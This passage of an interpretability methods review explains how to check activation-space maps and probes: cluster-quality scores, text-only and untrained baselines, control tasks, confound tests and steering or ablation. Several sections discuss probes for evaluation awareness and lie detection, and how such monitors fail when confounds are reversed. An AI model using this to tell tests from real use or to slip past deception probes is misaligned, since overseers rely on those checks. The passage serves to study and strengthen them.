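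*Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) uses precision and recall in a different sense, to measure how well the affinities agree with a set of labels before any map is made. No layout can recover groups that the affinities don't contain, so if expected groups are missing from a map, this check shows whether they were already missing from the affinities or were lost in the layout.

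Their precision is the share of a point's total affinity that goes to points with the same label. Their recall measures how well the points with one label are connected, and it depends on a weighting $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For full recall, a point needs a direct link to every other point with its label when $\alpha = 1$, but can reach them through a chain of points with that label when $\alpha = 0$. Suppose five points share a label and one of them has direct links to two others, while the remaining two are linked only to each other. The first point's recall is 2/4 for both values of $\alpha$. Linking it to one of the remaining two raises its recall to 3/4 for $\alpha = 1$ and to 1 for $\alpha = 0$.

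To test the measures, they used three well-separated groups of 50 points in the plane, similar to a dataset from Wattenberg and colleagues:

| Perplexity | Precision | Recall, $\alpha = 0$ | Recall, $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | Very low | Very low |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Below 0.68 |
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 80 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 149 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

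The best perplexity, judged by a combination of precision and recall, is 5 for $\alpha = 0$ and 68 for $\alpha = 1$. Both values are valid, because the lower one is enough to hold each group together and the higher one links all its members directly. A method that seems to choose the perplexity automatically therefore still requires someone to choose $\alpha$.

The figure of 68 also depends on a cut-off: van der Hoorn and colleagues drop the weakest links, which carry the last 10% of the total affinity. Each point in a group of 50 has only 49 neighbours within the group, so those links can give a perplexity of at most 49. At a perplexity of 68, at least about 8% of the affinity must go to other groups, but precision is still 1.00 because the cut-off removes those links.

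On real data, no single perplexity may work well for every class. In a dataset of 19,029 brain fibres in eight classes, the best overall perplexity for $\alpha = 0$ was 606, but one class needed 1,331 to become fully connected. At 1,331, other classes moved closer together on the map. The measures were more useful for diagnosing layout faults. One UMAP map split a class in two, although its recall showed that all its members were connected. Another run with the same settings kept the class whole.

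These measures can explain why an expected group is missing from the map, but they can't establish that the group exists in the activations. They use only the affinities, so they miss the same information about gaps as the map does. It would also be circular to choose the perplexity that best fits the labels and then present the separation of the labels as a discovery.

### Labels that don't match clusters

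Several of these checks use labels as the standard, but labels may not match the clusters in the data. Jeon, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Classes are Not Clusters*, point out that one class can consist of several clusters and that several classes can share one cluster. An accurate map can then look bad because it doesn't match the labels.

A researcher who computes only the silhouette score for "harmful" and "harmless" prompts can underestimate how clearly the activations are grouped, because each label may cover several clusters. Harmful prompts, for example, might form one cluster about fraud and another about weapons, with two clusters of harmless prompts between them. If these four clusters are tight, equal in size and at the corners of a square, with the same label on opposite corners, the score for the two labels is only about 0.29. It would be close to 1 if each cluster had its own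 label.

Van der Hoorn and colleagues found an example of merged classes in a dataset of 735 recordings of human activity, each with 561 numbers and one of six labels. In the neighbour graph that UMAP uses, 97% of one class's connection weight was within that class. Two other classes were mixed with each other, as were the remaining three, which suggested three clusters instead of six. Labels from a clustering algorithm set to find three groups agreed much better with the graph than the original labels did. But the algorithm used the same data, so this agreement doesn't independently confirm that there are three clusters.

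*Classes are Not Clusters* proposes two scores, Label-Trustworthiness and Label-Continuity, which estimate how far the classes form clusters in the original space and on the map, and compare the two. A map scores lower if it changes how separated the classes are, but not if it shows overlap that is already in the data. For the same reason, an interpretability paper that reports the silhouette score on a map should also report it for the activations.

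### Reliability scores for single points

A score for a whole map can hide a few badly placed points, or a whole group of them. *EMBEDR* (Johnson, Kath and Mani, 2022) therefore scores each point separately. It measures how far a point's affinities on the map differ from those in the data and tests whether the match is better than chance.

scDEED, which Xia, Lee and Li (2024), in *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings*, introduced, looks at the half of the dataset nearest to each point. It lists the map distances to these neighbours twice, once in their order of closeness in the original data and once in their order of closeness on the map, and computes the correlation between the lists. The method then repeats this on data with every feature shuffled separately. A point is dubious if its correlation is no higher than the 5th percentile of the shuffled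 scores, and trustworthy if it reaches the 95th. "Trustworthy" thus means only that the map did clearly better than it does for shuffled data.

One test of scDEED used 24,985 cells from Hydra, a small freshwater animal. On the published map, made at perplexity 40, scDEED classed 4.77% of the cells as dubious. One type of neuron appeared as two separate clusters, and scDEED flagged one of them. The two clusters had almost the same gene activity, so the split was probably false. At perplexity 230, which minimised the number of dubious cells, the two clusters joined and the dubious share fell to 0.51%.

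Liu and colleagues ran the test closest to interpretability, using activations from ResNet-18, an image network. Their perturbation score measures how easily a point could have landed somewhere else on the map. To calculate it, they shift the point's activations by a fixed distance forwards and backwards along each of the first three PCA directions. For each of the six shifts, they find the map position with the lowest loss while keeping all other points fixed. The score is the largest distance the point moves on the map. A high score means a modest change in the activations would send the point to a different place, often a different cluster.

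One test of the perturbation score combined photographs from CIFAR-10, the kind of data the network was trained on, with pictures of textures from another collection. On a t-SNE map at perplexity 100, some textures landed inside compact clusters of deer, trucks and cars. Someone without the labels would have taken them for ordinary members. The score distinguished the textures from the photographs in these clusters with an average AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.70 for a method based on kernel PCA. It is therefore useful for choosing which points to inspect, but far from reliable for judging any single point.

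High perturbation scores along the facing edges of two clusters would be a reason to doubt the gap between them. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this with 1,000 points from a rolled-up sheet, which t-SNE split in two at perplexity 150. The perturbation scores were high exactly along the split, while EMBEDR and scDEED flagged most of the sheet. Computing the exact score takes about 35 seconds per point on a laptop, or two days for 5,000 points. Using approximations and preselecting points near the edges of clusters reduces the average to about half a second per point.

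The perturbation score assumes that changing one point barely affects the others, which isn't true of a hub. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the score may miss distortions caused by the initialisation.

These methods often lead to different settings. For 4,821 mouse marrow cells, EMBEDR gave a best perplexity of 1,000 and scDEED gave 100. For 421 mouse stem cells, one version of scDEED gave 3, while a second score by Liu and colleagues, designed to detect small false clusters, gave 25. Developers of the competing methods made these comparisons, and each comparison favours its developers' own method. A point that several methods flag is suspect, but passing one method's test does not show that a map is reliable in general.

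### PCA as a second view

PCA can't create a gap, so a PCA plot can confirm a group seen in the t-SNE map. But two directions are seldom enough for text, as the Wikipedia paragraphs showed. Plotting a histogram along each of the first ten or twenty directions takes little extra effort, and the share of variance those directions cover shows how much the histograms leave out.

Whether PCA shows a gap between clusters depends on how much the data vary along the other axes. In the example with 100 dimensions, the axis with the gap has a variance of about 2.3 and each of the others has a variance of 1, so the first PCA direction shows the gap. If the standard deviation along the other axes doubles, their variance rises to 4. The gap is still as wide, but it now lies along the direction of least variance, so the first two PCA directions show a single cloud.

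A t-SNE map made from the first 50 PCA directions would then also fail to show the gap. scDEED would not detect this if it compared the map with the reduced data, as it does when PCA is part of the procedure. The silhouette score and the same-label share should therefore be computed on the full activations as well as the reduced ones. Even then, variation along the other 99 axes could hide a gap along a single axis, and finding it may require a probe that uses the labels to search for the direction.

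## Checking whether the model represents the attribute

Even a confirmed cluster in activation space doesn't establish that a model represents an attribute, because the cluster may reflect a confounding variable instead. A model can also represent an attribute without forming a cluster, by encoding it along a direction that hardly affects the distances between points.

Papers seldom define "represents". A reasonable standard is that a simple rule can read the attribute from the activations, that the rule follows the attribute rather than a confound, and that training made the attribute easy to read. Meeting this standard does not show that the model uses the attribute.

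### A direction without a cluster

An attribute can be easy to read from the activations and still be invisible on a map. Suppose that activations have 4,096 dimensions, that every coordinate carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and that the class centres for true and false statements are 3 apart along a single direction. Each centre is 1.5 standard deviations from the midpoint, so a linear rule that splits the points there is right about 93% of the time, and no other rule does better.

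This difference has little effect on the distances between statements. Two statements of the same class have an average squared distance of 2 × 4,096, or 8,192, with a standard deviation of about 181. The average for statements of different classes is only 9 higher, so the random variation is about 20 times as large as the difference between the classes. The size of the average itself doesn't matter, because t-SNE cancels a constant added to every squared distance. By a rough calculation, with 1,000 statements of each class, about 54% of a point's ten nearest neighbours share its class, compared with 50% by chance. A t-SNE map would probably show no groups, and the colours would look mixed. The silhouette score would be about 0.0005.

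A probe can find the direction, but it needs enough examples. A probe that uses the line between the two class averages is about 86% accurate with 1,000 training examples of each class, but only about 68% accurate with 100. So a weak probe result is also poor evidence that the model lacks the attribute.

Attributes can explain very unequal shares of the variance in trained networks too. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a small network that learned to classify two independent features of its input, one easy (linear) and one hard (nonlinear). Although the network's task at the last step was the same for both, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5%. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that rare features also tend to explain less variance than common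 ones of equal difficulty. A map of such a layer would mostly show the easy or common feature, although the network computes both.

### Clusters that follow the wording

Two studies from 2025 show the opposite problem, a real separation whose meaning is unclear. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* gave chat models the same questions with and without a one-sentence instruction to reason step by step. A linear classifier separated the hidden states of the two versions more consistently than those of texts on different scientific topics. The researchers take this as a sign that the models encode instruction following linearly.

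But the two versions of every prompt differ by the same 15 or so tokens. A model that detected the extra sentence but not its meaning would produce the same separation. Adding an unrelated instruction of equal length to the other prompts would help to distinguish these explanations. The researchers also added the difference between the two cluster centres to the hidden state at the final token, and report that the models then reasoned step by step without the instruction. They call this preliminary causal evidence, and it supports their claim better than the separation does.

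In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of malicious prompts with harmless content while keeping the grammar and length. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. On PCA plots of hidden states from three chat models, the malicious prompts and their cleaned versions lay together. Malicious prompts may therefore form a group on such a plot because of their phrasing rather than their meaning. The models could still represent harmfulness along a direction of small variance that the plots don't show, as in the calculation above.

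### Scoring a probe on held-out data

In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can perfectly separate almost any 4,097 points, however they are labeled. A probe's accuracy on its own training data therefore means little unless the examples far outnumber the dimensions. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* excluded two topics with fewer than 4,000 texts for this reason.

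Researchers must also choose the layer without using the test examples. Suppose 32 layers contain no information about an attribute, and a researcher tests a probe on each with 100 examples. Each accuracy has an expected value of 50% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the results were independent, the best of the 32 would reach about 60% by luck. Neighbouring layers usually give similar results, which reduces this inflation but doesn't eliminate it. *Why2Speak* (2026), a paper on models that can act or abstain, avoids it by using only the training data to choose layers. Near-copies of training examples in the test set also inflate accuracy, as with the synthetic facts behind some of the hallucination maps.

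### Control tasks

A probe can do well on held-out data and still reveal little about the network. For example, a probe trained to label words as nouns or verbs can memorise each word's usual label, because the same words occur in the training and test sentences. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

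*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that success on a control task depends on the representation as well as the probe, because control accuracy fell substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one. Low selectivity may therefore partly reflect a representation that makes individual words easy to identify.

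In interpretability, each label usually belongs to a whole prompt and no prompt recurs, so a probe trained on shuffled labels has nothing useful to memorise. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports 10.6% accuracy for such a control on a task with ten emotions, where chance is 10.0%. The control would be expected to score near chance whatever the network encodes, so this test is easy to pass.

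A better control preserves the shortcut that a probe might use. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) distinguish successful from failed hidden states. Success rates vary with a state's position, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone can't explain their scores.

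A probe can have high selectivity even if the representation encodes only a confound, because random labels break the link with every confound as well as with the attribute. In Hu and colleagues' data, harmful prompts were mostly commands and safe ones were search queries, so a probe that only recognised commands would have high selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore goes too far when it treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the attribute.

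### Comparing with untrained networks and plain text

A probe can predict an attribute from a network's activations even if the network didn't learn that attribute in training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows this with BERT, a language model, with its weights set at random. A probe trained on its activations for 300 sentences from film reviews predicted with nontrivial accuracy whether each sentence was positive or negative. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so a probe can still learn to detect words such as "awful".

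The paper recommends repeating each analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. For probes, this comparison eliminated some false discoveries and substantially reduced the remaining effects. Randomising only one block, or using a partly trained network, can show more precisely where the information comes from.

The other important baseline is a classifier that takes only the text as input. A common choice is a simple linear classifier that predicts the attribute from TF-IDF features, which are word counts that give less weight to words found in most texts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of model-internal information only to the extent that it beats both this kind of classifier and always guessing the most common class.

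Recent results show how much this comparison can matter:

- **Emotions.** In *From Encoding to Generation*, the best probe reached 63.6% accuracy. TF-IDF reached 54.6%, and a probe on the token embeddings, before any layer had processed them, reached 54.5%. Most of the probe's lead over chance was therefore already available from the words.
- **Sycophancy.** *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that TF-IDF came within 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC of the probes for Gemma-3-12B, and within 0.03 to 0.08 for Llama-3.1-8B.
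- **Sentiment.** According to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), activations gave an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.83 for TF-IDF. The paper attributes this to phrases such as "not bad", which a word count can't interpret.

A network computes its activations from the text, so a sufficiently powerful text classifier could always match a probe. If the probe beats a simple text classifier, the network has made the attribute easier to read. Otherwise the probe adds no evidence, though the network may still represent the attribute.

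The baseline also needs enough training examples, because too few can make a probe look better by comparison. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the AUROC of TF-IDF for toxicity rose from 0.836 with 500 labelled texts to 0.904 with about 5,082. Different kinds of text baseline can catch different shortcuts. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares its probes for authorship with four baselines, one of which uses 14 surface statistics such as text length and average word length. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) includes a baseline that uses only the number of characters in a prompt.

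A baseline should also be given all the text the model has processed. Before the model reasoned, probes in *Why2Speak* did only modestly better than a classifier trained on the input text, but afterwards they did substantially better. The researchers conclude that the model represents additional information about its decision during reasoning. That is plausible, but the reasoning may state the decision in words, so a classifier also trained on the reasoning would be a harder test.

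### Matching wording, length and format

Baselines measure how much a confound could explain, and matched data are meant to remove it. The cleanest design varies the attribute and the suspected confound independently.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) did this for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use. Earlier work trained probes on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, which also differ in format, since many benchmark questions are multiple choice. Devbunova matched the lengths of these two sets and added two more: user requests rewritten as benchmark questions, and free-form prompts from a dialogue test. All activations came from Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation.

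| Probe's training data | Benchmark questions | Prompts from a dialogue test | User requests | User requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and user requests only | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four sets | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe had clearly learned to recognise the format. Rewriting user requests in an academic tone had almost no effect, so the rigid template mattered rather than the formal style. The evidence is weaker for Devbunova's conclusion that the second probe learned the underlying concept. That probe was trained and tested on prompts from the same four sets. All the free-form evaluation prompts came from one dialogue dataset and were shorter than the others, so the probe could have learned to recognise that dataset. Both probes also classified every prompt from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as ordinary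 use.

Matched pairs of prompts give tighter control. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs matched in style, length and topic. The prompts in each pair differ only in wording that indicates a test or ordinary use. The paper then tests the probe on other datasets. The matching excludes many confounds, but the probe could still respond to words such as "benchmark" without detecting the situation they describe.

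Masking words is another way to test the role of vocabulary. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, computer science and electrical engineering were no longer linearly separable after the researchers masked 10% of the keywords. Most other pairs of topics stayed highly separable until 50% to 60% of the keywords were masked. For those pairs, the separation doesn't depend on a few specialist terms, though it could still reflect differences in style.

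### Testing on new datasets

A probe that has learned an attribute should work on data from other sources, but many probes don't. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports that probes for language learners' proficiency lost 37.9% of their performance on new collections of texts, and suggests that the probes had learned to use language and topic instead of proficiency. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes for truth failed even on negated statements.

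The harmfulness clusters in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* had a similar problem. The researchers built a classifier that compares a new prompt with the centres of the harmful and harmless clusters. On a public moderation dataset, the version for Qwen2 detected 20% to 51% of the harmful texts, depending on the category. After they added a small number of examples of the relevant kind to the harmful cluster, it detected 83% to 95%.

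A probe's failure on new data doesn't prove that the model lacks the attribute, because the probe may have learned the wrong direction. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) argues that the concepts deception probes look for are linearly present but that the probes learn spurious correlations. It restricts probes to selected PCA directions to prevent this. The right directions are hard to find, however, and rankings based on the training data and on the new data both failed to recover them.

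Success on new data isn't conclusive either, since the new datasets may share the old confound. A stricter test reverses the confound, so that a probe relying on it gives the wrong answer. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) applied this test to eight probes from earlier work on detecting truth, lies or deception. They had three language models answer factual questions, both as ordinary assistants and in roles such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The probes had to rank true answers above false ones.

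At first, the system prompt (the instructions that set the model's role) gave the answer away, since only the false answers followed a role-play prompt. The researchers then placed the true and false answers after the same role-play prompt. In another test, they set truth against obedience to an instruction. For example, the model had to give the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, but the correct answer appeared in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets. The table gives AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

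| Probe's training data | Different system prompts | Same role-play prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stated under honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Facts, plus questions with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

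In the test that set truth against obedience, an AUROC near 0 means that a probe almost always ranked the wrong answer above the right one, so it was tracking obedience or something closely related. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean that it did no better than chance. The other two confound tests set truth against the likelihood of an answer and against the beliefs of the character the model was playing. Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests.

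The last row is the researchers' own probe, which passed all three tests. They note that this is unsurprising, because they designed its training data to break these correlations. Its high score on the role-play answers is more informative. They expect that other confounds remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on all three confound tests but scored only 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same role-play prompt. Passing a set of confound tests is therefore evidence against only the confounds tested.

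### Changing the activations

The two main kinds of intervention are steering, which adds a direction to the activations to see whether the behaviour appears, and ablation, which removes a direction to see whether the behaviour disappears.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* uses steering to distinguish two attributes that usually go together. The researchers computed two directions for each of three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the average hidden states of harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the request. The refusal direction is the difference between the averages for refused and accepted requests at the last token of the whole input, which includes the markers that the chat format adds after the request. On Llama2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means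 the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

Both directions could make models refuse harmless requests. On Llama3, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction. On Qwen2 and Llama2, the harmfulness direction was much less effective. These results alone don't show that the two directions have different meanings, since both lead to refusals.

The researchers therefore added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Steering harmless requests along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", whereas steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction led to refusal in one task and to an affirmative answer in the other. A general push towards refusing can't explain both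 results, so they are much stronger evidence that the model represents harmfulness than two clusters are.

The comparison is limited because it changes both the direction and the tokens it is applied to. The researchers applied the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the added question. They applied the refusal direction to all input tokens, because it had little effect otherwise. They also adapted the question to each model, since smaller models sometimes answered the original request instead. Harmfulness may also not be a single direction. When the researchers steered requests about hatred, harassment and violence towards harmlessness on Qwen2, a direction computed from the same category changed the answer to "No" in 100% of cases, compared with 32% for a direction from political campaigning and 52% for the average direction over all categories.

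Ablation has a different weakness. Researchers often remove the direction that a probe found, then take a large drop in the model's accuracy as evidence that the model needed the attribute and a small drop as evidence that it didn't. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) examined small models trained on tasks such as tracking nested brackets. Jiang trained a new probe after each removal and found that it recovered the original accuracy in every case checked, so the ablation had not removed the attribute.

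For example, suppose a network stores the same value $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Ablating that copy leaves $(0, y)$, so a new probe can still read $y$ perfectly from the second. If the rest of the network uses the first copy, its accuracy collapses, and if it uses the second, nothing changes. Neither result shows whether the network could perform its task without $y$.

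Jiang's remedy is to remove one probe direction after another until no linear probe does better than chance, then compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing equally many random directions. In two pretrained models, removing the probe directions lowered relative accuracy by 0.71 and 0.89, while removing random directions lowered it by less than 0.03. Representations that had seemed unimportant turned out to account for most of the models' accuracy on the task. The method leaves nonlinear traces of the attribute in place. It may also remove other information that shares the probe directions, so the drop isn't necessarily due to the attribute alone.

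Interventions can also succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov and colleagues, cited by Jiang, showed that changing a set of directions can alter the output as if a feature had changed, but do so by activating a normally dormant pathway. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that other parts of a network can compensate for an ablation, and that some causal methods find explanations even in random networks. It recommends still using interventions, but making them more targeted and testing the results against random networks. The question about harm is a good example of a more targeted test because two explanations predict opposite answers to it.

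### The evidence each claim needs

| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Groups are visible | Maps made with several settings and starts. For groups in activation space, also scores computed there and a comparison with null data | Whether the groups follow the attribute or a confound |
| The attribute is decodable | A probe that beats chance and the most common class on held-out data, with no near-copies of the training examples and no use of the test data to choose the layer | Whether the probe reads a confound, and whether training made the attribute easy to read |
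| The model represents the attribute | A probe that also beats text-only and untrained baselines, and that works on matched data, on new datasets and when likely confounds are reversed | Confounds that nobody has tested, and whether the model uses the attribute |
| The model uses the attribute | All of the above, plus interventions that change behaviour as predicted and more than random changes of the same size do. After an ablation, a newly trained probe should be at chance | Whether the change also affected other information or activated an unusual pathway |
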